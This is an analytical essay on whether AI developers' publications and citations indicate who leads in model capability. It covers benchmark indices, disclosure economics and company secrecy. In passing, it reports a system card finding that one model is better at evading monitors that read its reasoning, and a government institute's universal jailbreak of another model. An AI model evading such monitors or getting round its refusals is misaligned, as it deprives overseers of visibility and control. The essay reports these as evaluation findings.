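# Whether publication practices track which AI developers lead in capability

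## What developers disclose and what it means to lead

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the West and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Each largely decides for itself what to tell the public about a new model. It may describe how it built the model, how the model scored on tests and what dangers testing found, or it may withhold some or all of this. Outsiders read this material for signs of who is ahead, which is justified only if what developers publish is consistently related to how capable their models are.

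Several groups have practical reasons to ask whether publication practices track which developers lead. Legislators who write rules for the most advanced models need to know which companies the rules should cover. University researchers want to know whether the techniques they read about are the ones the leading companies use now or the ones they used some years ago. A company that wrongly believes it is behind may rush unnecessarily. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who feared that without public funding for computing, a few companies would end up with insights "that are hard to publish".

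### Four meanings of "lead"

People who say that a developer leads may mean that it has the best released model, the most capable one that people outside the company can use. They may instead mean that it has the best internal model, whether or not that model has been released. Some mean that it is improving fastest, though a developer can improve faster than all its rivals while still trailing them. In discussions of industrial strategy, the leader is often the developer with the most resources, chiefly the chips and money to train the next model.

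For released models, the most convenient measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score per model. The calculation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* follows item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A model whose capability equals the difficulty should therefore score 50%, and a steeper slope means the expected score rises faster as capability increases. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI share a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so a model at 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch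 estimates all these numbers together, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. On Epoch AI's trend line, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate is nearly 15 if calculated from only the first and last record-holders in its table of reasoning models, o1-mini and Claude Fable 5. According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

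The lead on this index is usually small. When Claude Fable 5 took the record from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, it scored 162.5 to its rival's 161.7, and Epoch's 90% intervals for the two models, each about six points wide, overlap almost entirely. The top place had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Scores also shift as Epoch adds data and refits the whole model. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, scored 155.1 in one edition and 152.6 in another. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch wrote with Google DeepMind researchers and with funding from that company, although the index belongs to Epoch alone, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

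In late April 2026 the four meanings of "lead" pointed to four different companies. OpenAI had the best released model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which had just set an ECI record of 161.7. Anthropic had an unreleased model, Mythos, that seemed slightly better than the newly released GPT-5.5 at carrying out a cyberattack. Shakeel Hashim read tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that way in his Transformer newsletter article *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), though AISI rated GPT-5.5 the best in the world on individual cyber tasks. Meta had improved the most in a year among the big American developers. Its best score rose 19.5 points, from 133.0 in April 2025 to 152.6, compared with just under 15 points for OpenAI. xAI arguably led on resources. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP), more than seven times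 its estimate for GPT-5.

These four answers are not equally firm. Anyone with an account could test GPT-5.5, whereas the case for Anthropic rested on one kind of task and one unreleased model. Outsiders could not tell what else the other companies had in-house. Epoch labels its entries for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative" and has no compute figure for GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. There is also no common scale for internal models. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, built mostly on private benchmarks, and according to online notes by hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

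Even among released models, which one leads depends on the task. When GPT-6 Astra topped the ECI at 166, Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it was well ahead in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a separate composite index, yet Astra came out ahead in building interactive 3D scenes and in a trial test of robotics. Highly ranked models can also fall short on office work. Hong tried six models, including the top two on the ECI, on real work from Epoch's staff, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

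### Method and result

Most of what a developer publishes about a model concerns either method or results. The method is how the company made the model: the network design, the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), the data, the amount of computing and the training procedure. The results are what the finished model can do and what it does badly. Outsiders need results to rank models, and they need the method to copy the work or to estimate what it cost and how soon a rival could match it. A developer can publish detailed results without disclosing its method, and publication channels differ mainly in how much of each they include.

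Research papers describe methods in the most detail. Scientists expect a paper to explain enough for someone else to repeat the work, and *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) opens with a 2024 post in which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this point to Elon Musk. Many AI papers first appear as preprints, posted online before peer review. But the results in a paper usually concern a technique, often tested on a small or older model, and companies are not expected to write papers about their best products. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told Albergotti that big technology companies still published many papers but had become less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked. A long list of publications is therefore weak evidence that a company is open about the models that determine whether it leads.

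A technical report looks like a paper but carries no such expectation, since the developer writes it about its own product and no journal reviews it. The best-known case is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gives many results. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated American bar exam, at about the 90th percentile of candidates, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 had been near the 10th. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% and GPT-3.5 got 70.0%. The report also includes poor results, such as a rating below the 5th percentile on the programming-contest site Codeforces. It describes the method in general terms, as a Transformer-type network trained on public and licensed data and later adjusted with human feedback. It also contains a real finding about method. OpenAI fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, that relates a model's prediction error L to its training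 compute C. Fitted to much smaller models, which used "at most 10,000x less compute than GPT-4", the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. But OpenAI rescaled the chart's compute axis so that GPT-4 equals 1, so readers can't tell how much compute GPT-4 took. The figure in circulation, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is Epoch AI's estimate.

System cards, which developers issue alongside a model, describe the risks the company tested for, what it found, and the safeguards it added. The findings are often the least flattering results a company publishes. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi reviews OpenAI's card for its November 2026 models. Both models reach "Critical" for cybersecurity on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities, and in some tests Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI also confirmed in the card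 that it had been using the models internally. It described Astra as its first "externally released" model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, which leaves open the possibility that an unreleased model reached that level earlier.

When a developer releases a model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, anyone who downloads them can see the network's design and size and test the model without asking permission. The download does not include the training data or the training method. The label "fully open" is confusing here because *Open and Closed* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, applies it to any model with a recognised open-source licence, whatever its developer has withheld about the data.

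Open weights help outsiders estimate how much compute went into training a model. Among models from November and December 2025, Epoch AI's table has compute estimates for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, but none for the closed GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Open weights are only part of the reason, because the usual estimate multiplies the number of parameters in use by the amount of training text, and outsiders still depend on the developer for the second figure. Open-weight models are also an imperfect guide to the released frontier, since the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026.

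A benchmark score shows only how a model performed. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra five scores on its index, from 43 to 57 depending on the effort setting the user chooses, and notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. That 14-point spread is larger than most gaps between rivals, so a score means little without the setting. RedMonk adds that developers typically report their own scores, that prompts and numbers of attempts vary, and that the test questions may have been in a model's training data. Epoch AI runs tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards to limit the effect of favourable selection.

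Safeguards also make capability harder to measure. When Artificial Analysis tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the safeguards passed about 8% of the tasks to an older model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, so evaluators had to choose between measuring the model alone and the product with its safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5, but evaluators could not independently test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

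The launch post on a company's website is the most accessible channel and gives the least detail about methods. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has headings on professional documents, computer use, code, cybersecurity, safety and pricing, but none on training. Developers occasionally volunteer a new kind of measurement. Late in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI shared the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a gauge of progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and a base model is one that has not yet had the further training that makes it an assistant. Such a series could help outsiders judge a developer's pace more directly than launch scores do, but they could not learn from it how the developer achieved that pace.

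### From the Transformer to GPT-4

Companies used to publish method and result together. In 2017, Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The paper described the design, the data and the hardware, including the three and a half days of training on eight processors. Albergotti credits the paper's wide circulation with speeding up the development of large language models, including OpenAI's GPT series. OpenAI, which later became a competitor of Google, based those models on the Transformer.

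When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld mainly the model, not the method. It described GPT-2 in a paper but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let customers use the model but withheld its size, architectural details, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" but did not explain how much weight it gave each.

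By February 2024, withholding research had become common practice among the leading companies. Albergotti wrote that some had told staff to keep their advances secret or stop publishing papers altogether, and that when he asked the unnamed head of one major AI company about plans to publish discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Google had shared little about the inner workings of its Gemini models, though press accounts of stricter publication rules at Google DeepMind came a year later. Anthropic said it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta was the exception, publishing its research and letting almost anyone use its Llama models. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the startup Imbue, complained that the new secrecy had "put a damper on academic investigations".

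### The safety case for withholding

Commercial interest can explain much of this secrecy, but the safety argument does not depend on companies' motives. Some abilities of advanced models, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, can do serious harm. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and ban accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that others run, and it cannot recall them. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher quoted by Albergotti, warns that skilled attackers could download such a system, disable its safety features and build their own versions. Publishing a training method has a similar but less direct effect, because another group with enough chips could then build an equally capable model without the safeguards. It may also shorten the time the original developer has to make its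 own model safe before others catch up.

Recent models make the argument stronger than it was in 2019, when the worry was mass-produced text. Anthropic wrote that models of the Mythos class had reached a threshold where they "present significant risks", and it added new safeguards to Fable 5 for the public release. Safeguards are fragile even when the developer keeps control of the model. The newsletter Transformer reported that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique for getting round its refusals. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. It is harder still to protect a model that anyone can alter at home.

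The argument does not cover everything that companies withhold. It is strongest for weights and detailed recipes, and much weaker for a bare figure such as total training compute, which is of little use to a criminal, though a rival might learn something from it. It is often a reason to disclose results, because governments and users can hardly prepare for a dangerous ability that nobody has told them about. OpenAI's publication of its own "Critical" finding on cybersecurity fits that reasoning. When a company leaves out the compute figure, an outsider cannot tell whether it did so out of caution or for commercial advantage, and the company may have both in mind. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI conceded that further transparency would have scientific value, and said it planned to share more technical details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh that value against competition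 and safety.

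## The view that published research shows who leads

When companies still published their methods along with their results, an outsider could follow progress in AI by reading research papers. Many analysts still rank developers and countries by how much research they publish and how often other researchers cite it.

People who think published research shows which AI developers lead have good reasons. A company that trains the best models keeps running into problems that nobody has solved, such as how to keep a very large network stable during training or how to make a program that predicts text follow instructions, so its researchers are likely to invent the new methods. They are also likely to want to publish them, because scientists build careers on papers. A company that forbids publication may lose recruits to one that allows it, and a well-known paper raises a company's standing. Strauss,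 Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, write that research on alignment, which means getting models to behave as people intend, helped bring Anthropic and OpenAI to prominence.

Citations should then separate the important papers from the routine ones. Large training runs are expensive, so a team that uses a rival's technique in one, as OpenAI did with Google's Transformer, has presumably checked that the technique works. If researchers mostly cite what they use, citation counts roughly measure adoption, and the company whose methods others adopt most probably understands them best.

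Companies also build the largest AI model in a given year 96% of the time and the leading benchmarks 91% of the time, according to a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which Eastwood summarises in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. About 70% of people with a doctorate in AI went to work in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Because companies employ so many of the scientists and build nearly all the largest models, their papers seem the natural place to look for evidence of who leads.

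### Rankings of companies and countries

This inference is clearest in *A Bibliographic Study on Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023), which names Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Tencent as the leading players in AI research and development in a passage about publication counts. The list omits OpenAI, although the paper appeared in August 2023, five months after GPT-4. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, are more careful. They compared a decade of company and university papers to measure companies' influence on research, which is narrower than a lead in capability.

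The December 2024 edition of the *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers 691 companies. Google's parent Alphabet comes first with 11,213 AI publications, while Microsoft has 10,706, IBM 7,978 and Tencent 4,915. Alphabet and Microsoft were still on top in 2025, according to Poleg's *Companies Publishing the Most AI Research*, though Poleg cautions that his chart does not measure quality. One way to allow for quality is to look only at the most selective venues. CSET, the Georgetown centre that houses ETO, does this in *Using PARAT to Rank Companies by Top AI Conference Publications*, which ranks companies by their relative output at top AI conferences.

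Published research is also used to rank countries, and China usually comes first. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) reports one such ranking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives China 20.6% of all citations to AI papers in 2024 and the United States 12.6%. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which counts only the most-cited 10% of papers, put China first in 69 of 74 technologies in its 2026 update. These include natural language processing, the field that language models come from, where the United States had been narrowly ahead.

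But most of the leading models are American. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable American models in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones (59 and 35 in the Stanford HAI web edition), and the top two models on the ECI in November 2026 were American. ASPI describes its count as a measure of research effort that points to a country's future technological level, and says outright that it does not measure the current level. So although today's models can't refute that forecast, the count can't show who is ahead now.

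### The 2023 study of company research

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) make the view testable in *Who is leading in AI?* by comparing publication counts with training compute. Their data stop in June 2023, so the results are dated.

The authors took their papers from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work. They gave each company one standard score for its citations among the 100,000 most-cited AI works and another for its number of notable AI systems, then added the two and kept the top 25 companies. They used both scores because a ranking by total citations alone would have excluded OpenAI, which was small. They then dropped two companies that had qualified through a single outlier and collected the remaining 23 companies' AI and machine-learning papers, including preprints, from January 2010 to June 2023, for a total of 66,175. Because older papers have had longer to gather citations,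 the authors counted only citations from the year of publication and the next three years.

Microsoft published the most, with 14,550 papers. Google had 10,094, excluding DeepMind, which is counted separately because it had long operated independently. Google had the most citations in total, since its papers averaged 43 each and Microsoft's 23. Small laboratories averaged far more citations per paper, with 125 for OpenAI's 163 papers and 91 for DeepMind's 755. The pattern was similar for citations per author per year, with 96 for OpenAI, 47 for DeepMind and 26 for Microsoft. Most Chinese companies scored well below the American ones on this measure, although the computer-vision company SenseTime reached 37.

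The study's training compute figures come from Epoch AI's database of publicly documented systems. The compute used in Google's largest announced training run had grown about 10 million-fold in 11 years. OpenAI's and Meta's had each grown about a million-fold in six years, while the average for notable systems had grown about 4,000-fold in the same time.

The last part of the study comes closest to the argument about adoption. The authors listed the techniques described in a survey of large language models, from network designs to ways of prompting. They traced each technique to the paper that introduced it and noted where that paper's authors worked. They then recorded which techniques were used by each of the ten largest language models with public documentation, including Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Chinchilla, Meta's LLaMA and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Of the techniques that came at least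 partly from companies, 26 were used by at least one of the ten models. Google originated 14 of these, OpenAI five and Meta three. Across the ten models, Google's techniques were adopted 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times.

Cottier and colleagues concluded that Google, OpenAI and Meta led across the critical metrics, but their figures give less support to using publication counts to identify who was training the largest models.

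| Company | AI papers, 2010 to June 2023 | Citations per paper | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 | Not among the top three |
| Google (without DeepMind) | 10,094 | 43 | Second: PaLM 2, about 7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 | Behind the record throughout, by about 6-fold at the closest |
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 | First: GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Anthropic | Too new to count | Too new to count | Third: Claude 2, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP |

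The number of papers is a poor guide to which developers lead. Microsoft published 89 times as many papers as OpenAI, but OpenAI trained the larger model, with help from a partnership with Microsoft that began in 2019. Citations per paper are a better guide because they rank OpenAI first, but they also rank Meta above Google, whose largest training run was much larger than any of Meta's. They also leave out Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and had the third-largest training run on record before it had a publication record that anyone could score.

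Compute is only an input, so the table does not compare capability directly. OpenAI led in both, since GPT-4 was also the most capable released model and, as The Decoder reported, stayed dominant for about a year. The order of the other companies is less certain because developers differ in how efficiently they use compute. Epoch AI, where this work was done, no longer relies on papers to follow the industry. Its *Leading AI companies* describes databases of model releases, compute and workforce.

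Adding up 13 years of papers also favours companies that were important a long time ago. IBM published more AI papers than Google between 2010 and 2016, and a paper from those years counts as much in the total as one from 2022. The paper checks for this by splitting the data into 2010–2016 and 2017–2023. Google and Microsoft had the most citations in both periods, so the totals are stable, but this is partly because they respond slowly to change. During the later period, OpenAI went from a new laboratory to the holder of the compute record.

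### What the counts miss

OpenAlex's records for the small laboratories were poor, and OpenAI's were the worst. The catalogue listed 81 works under OpenAI's name, although the name appeared in the authors' raw affiliation text for 236. Cottier and colleagues therefore collected titles from OpenAI's website, matched them to the catalogue and added 82 works by hand, which doubled the total. The GPT-3 paper, one of the most influential in the field, was not initially linked to the company. The catalogue also credited OpenAI with a 2017 reprint of AlexNet, a famous image-recognition paper from 2012 that had no company authors. Cottier and colleagues removed the reprint, which had 18,199 citations.

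These corrections changed the results a good deal. OpenAI's total citations rose from about 13,000 to 20,000, which moved it up only one place. Its citations per author per year fell from 163 to 96, because the added papers brought in more authors. OpenAI still ranked high on that average, but a measure that drops by two-fifths after a data correction can't show which of two closely matched developers leads. Semantic Scholar, another catalogue, reported about twice as many citations as OpenAlex on average, but 4.2 times as many for OpenAI and 3.6 times as many for DeepMind. If Semantic Scholar is right, the study most understates the citations of laboratories that publish little and get cited a lot.

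Citation lag is harder to correct. Before a paper gains a citation, other researchers have to read it, try the idea and publish their own work, and then a database has to record the citation. In the 2023 study, a paper from January 2016 had four years to gather citations, while one from January 2023 had five months. The catalogue was also thin for the most recent years because Microsoft Academic Graph, one of its main sources, stopped adding entries in May 2021. Cottier and colleagues repeated their count with a window of one year after publication and got the same top five companies by total citations. This is good evidence that the choice of window did not drive the ranking, but changing the window cannot correct for papers too new to have been cited. ETO warns that lags in its own tracker most affect new companies and those that have recently begun to publish more.

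The citation lag matters more now than it did in 2023, because a model typically holds the top of the ECI for only a few weeks, and hardly any paper gathers a meaningful number of citations in that time. A citation ranking can at best identify a group of companies that have been strong for years.

The counts also miss much of what Chinese companies do. Cottier and colleagues note that a large part of Chinese AI research appears outside the academic venues that OpenAlex covers, and that Tencent had received more patents since 2010 than Microsoft or Google. Tencent had fewer than 10 citations per author up to 2016 and more than 30 afterwards, about level with Microsoft, so the average over the whole period doesn't show how quickly it improved. Stanford HAI's newer figures are also incomplete, because they cover only English-language papers and 39% of the AI publications from 2024 have no known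 country, more than twice the share attributed to China.

The count of innovations has a different fault, circularity. It included a technique only if somebody had published it, and a model only if its developer had said how it worked. The authors left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for lack of public information, so the ten "largest" models did not include the two largest. Suppose OpenAI had invented a better training method for GPT-4 and kept it secret. The count would have missed both the invention, because no paper described it, and its use, because GPT-4 was not in the sample. The count can show whose published ideas other developers used, but it cannot support the claim that the best developers publish their inventions, because it included only published ones.

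Cottier and colleagues saw a small example of this. When a model's error spikes during training, engineers can return to a saved copy and restart from there. Google's researchers reported doing this with PaLM. Cottier and colleagues suspected that many other teams had done the same without mentioning it, and excluded the technique from their study.

The ranking also depends partly on how one divides the credit. Three of the 26 techniques come from the Transformer paper alone, because Cottier and colleagues counted its general design, its encoder-decoder form and its way of marking word order separately. Meta and OpenAI swap places if prompting a model with examples is not counted as an innovation. The researchers advise "particular caution" with this part of the study. Google easily remains first under these different choices, which is evidence that it did more than any other company to shape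 the documented models of the time, even though it did not have the largest model.

More recent citation counts match the list of leading developers even less closely. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and only six of those of 2024, yet they made over 90% of notable models in 2025. The fall is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because papers that companies wrote with universities are counted separately, and Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 15 organisations that Stanford HAI charts for highly cited papers from 2021 to 2024, though in 2025 OpenAI released 19 notable models, more than anyone else, and Anthropic released seven. BlueDot Impact's *State of AI in different countries* calls the number of top publications a flawed measure of progress on advanced AI, because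 many of the most important advances come from companies, which publish much less than universities.

### Leading in safety research

The view fits the evidence better in research on safety and reliability. Strauss and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, including Stanford, MIT and Berkeley. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used keyword searches and a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They split the credit for each paper by authorship, so a company with two of four authors got half the paper and half its citations. Anthropic had the most citations for safety and reliability papers, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each had far more than any of the universities.

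These are three of the strongest developers, and the list was a fairly good guide in 2025. It also includes Anthropic, which the 2023 study could not score. OpenAlex held no Anthropic papers, so the researchers who compiled the list collected them from the company's website. They did not do the same for Meta, and they say that they probably underestimate corporate research as a result.

The order within the top three is much less certain. The data leave out citations of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Including them would raise OpenAI's total for all its generative AI research in the study, 17,709, by almost three-quarters. If the paper counts as alignment work, as Strauss and colleagues describe it elsewhere, OpenAI would also overtake Anthropic in safety research, because Anthropic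 has 8,127 citations for all its research.

The choice of subfield affects the ranking as much as the missing paper does. Across all generative AI research, Google DeepMind leads by a wide margin with 69,453 citations, more than the top four universities combined, and Anthropic comes last of the five companies. In safety research alone, the same collection of papers puts Anthropic first. Fifteen months after the data end, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the ECI record. The safety ranking was consistent with this result, but in March 2025 the data gave no reason to prefer it to the general ranking.

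Even with perfect data, a published subfield would probably be a weak guide to capability, because companies choose which subfields to publish in. Anthropic has a stated policy of holding back findings on capabilities, so its citations come mostly from work it was willing to share with rivals. A company with equally good safety researchers and a stricter policy would score lower, whatever its models could do. Comparison with universities also adds little, because they hardly compete in building large models. Stanford HAI counted one notable model from academia in 2025 and 87 from industry. If a company has more citations than Stanford, we can infer that it influences the research agenda, but not whether it is ahead of xAI or DeepSeek, which the study does not cover.

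Citations may also follow a lead in capability rather than reveal it. Many people use ChatGPT and Claude, so researchers have a practical reason to read and cite what OpenAI and Anthropic write about how such models behave. In that case, a company would rise in the citation rankings after its models had become popular, when anyone could already have learned of its lead by trying them.

Safety research overlaps with capability research, though. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training, is a central method of alignment research. It is also on Cottier and colleagues' list of innovations, because it makes models more useful as well as better behaved. A company that is good at it can probably build a better assistant from the same base model. But rivals can read the papers, so the inventor's remaining advantage lies mostly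 in what the papers leave out, such as the data and the many small training choices.

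## The view that leading developers withhold what matters most

Companies have the most reason to keep secret whatever put them ahead. If they act on that reason, today's leaders publish their ordinary work, while the methods that separate the best developer from the second best stay inside the company until rivals find them too. People who hold this view expect the best companies to publicise their results but withhold their methods, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Economists explained both behaviours decades earlier, when they studied why firms disclose some things to investors and customers and withhold others.

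### Why companies publish their scores

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality at no cost will usually do so, even if the quality is mediocre. For example, suppose many companies each have a model, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score, and customers pay according to the score they expect. If no company published its score, customers would assume the average, 50, so every company above 50 would gain by publishing. Once those companies had published, customers would realise that the rest average 25, so every company above 25 would gain by publishing too. This would continue until only a company with a score of 0 had nothing to gain.

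Let V be the value customers place on a company that doesn't publish its score. A company publishes whenever its score is above V, so V must equal the average of all scores at or below V. That average is less than V unless V is the lowest possible score, so V must be the lowest possible score. Economists call this result unravelling, and it means that customers should treat silence as a sign of a low score.

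Benchmark scores nearly meet the conditions. A company can easily publish them once it has run the tests, and customers can check many of them by using the model. This is a good explanation of why launch posts are full of scores. It may also explain why OpenAI reported GPT-4's very low rating on Codeforces, since programmers would have noticed a missing programming result.

But unravelling happens only if outsiders know that the company has the information, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. If some firms have nothing to report, a firm with bad news can keep quiet and be mistaken for one of them. Everyone assumes that a large developer has run the standard coding tests, so a missing coding score looks suspicious. Hardly anyone outside the company knows whether it has compared its model with a rival's at, say, remembering a long conversation, so it can withhold an unflattering comparison without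 hurting its reputation.

*Discretionary disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) added a fixed cost, c, which a manager bears when disclosing, for example because competitors learn something useful. As Zhu explains in lecture slides on the paper, the manager then withholds any news below a threshold. With the invented scores above, and leaving aside the model's allowance for risk, a company discloses if its score x, minus c, is greater than V, the value customers place on a silent company. When c is 10, the threshold is 20, because customers value silent companies at 10, the average of scores from 0 to 20, and a company scoring exactly 20 would also get 10 by disclosing.

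In Verrecchia's model, when publishing has a fixed cost, weak companies withhold and strong ones publish, because the strong ones gain far more than they lose. The model is therefore not a general argument that valuable secrets stay secret, though it is sometimes taken as one. Leaders would withhold only if the cost of publishing rose faster than the benefit as their lead grew.

### Why the best methods stay secret

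Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows, and argues that managers who hold both proprietary and nonproprietary information will disclose selectively. A released model's score is mostly nonproprietary, since a rival cannot build anything with it. A training method is proprietary, and its value to a rival depends on how long the rival would otherwise have taken to find it.

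In a second invented example, a company gains 10 units of value from publishing any method, through reputation and easier hiring. It also loses 3 units for every month by which it leads its rivals on that method, because publishing gives those months away. The net gain from publishing is 10 − 3m, where m is the lead in months, which is positive only when the lead is shorter than about 3.3 months.

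| Lead on the method | Cost of publishing now | Net gain | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 | 7 | Publishes at once |
| 3 months | 9 | 1 | Publishes at once |
| 4 months | 12 | −2 | Waits about 3 weeks |
| 12 months | 36 | −26 | Waits almost 9 months |

Companies keep any method that is more than about 3.3 months ahead to themselves, so their papers don't reveal substantial leads. A reader of this month's papers couldn't tell a company with a method 12 months ahead from one with a method four months ahead. The last column is based on the assumption that rivals catch up by one month every month, so each method's lead eventually shrinks enough for the company to publish it. If so, a historian could work out much later who had led. In practice, some methods would never appear, because a company gains little by describing something that its rivals have already described.

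The numbers are arbitrary, and changing them moves the cut-off. Doubling the benefit of publishing raises it to 6.7 months, and doubling the value of each month of lead lowers it to 1.7. Patents could reduce what a developer loses by publishing, since an inventor with a strong patent can publish and still charge for the idea. *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* (Grasso, 2026) cites people in the industry who say patents do this well in pharmaceuticals but poorly in AI. Their usual example is the Transformer, which Google partly patented and the whole industry used for free.

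The benefit is harder to establish. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that people at the leading companies hardly read conference papers any more, but adds that those companies still rely on such papers when hiring. That fits the example fairly well, because the papers keep their value as credentials even when they no longer contain the newest methods. But the researcher complained about exaggeration and fakery, not that the papers were out of date. The complaint has some support. SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, tried to reproduce the 168 papers that the ICML conference had picked for oral presentation in 2026 from 23,918 submissions. It completed 105 reproductions and could confirm more than 80% of the claims in only eight of them. Many of the failures came from missing files or code that would not run, so they don't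 show that the claims were false. Still, a leading company could ignore the published literature because it is unreliable, without knowing anything better itself.

The larger difficulty for an outsider is that a company may be silent about its methods either because it is too far ahead to publish or because it has nothing to publish. In a hypothetical group of ten companies, one is hiding a method more than 3.3 months ahead, five have found nothing new, and four publish what they have. A silent company then has a one in six chance of being the one with the big lead, up from one in ten before anyone looked at its publications. Under these assumptions, silence is weak evidence of a lead, and it gets weaker as more companies have nothing to publish.

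A company might also use secrecy to appear more capable than it is. When Google DeepMind's new publication rules became known in 2025, a reader commenting on Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) suspected that the company was using them to suggest hidden strengths it did not have. No evidence has emerged to support that suspicion, but a company without hidden strengths can still be secretive more easily than it can fake a high score on a public test.

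### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google DeepMind's publication rules are the best-documented case of a leading company deciding to publish less. The Financial Times reported them in April 2025, citing seven unnamed current and former research scientists at the company. In the passage that Slashdot reproduces, they describe a tougher vetting process and more bureaucracy. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before release. Two people said that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said that the company was most reluctant to publish papers whose innovations competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad beside others. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

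According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. The reply confirms that the policies were changing, but the evidence for the embargo's length and the reasons behind it still comes from the anonymous scientists.

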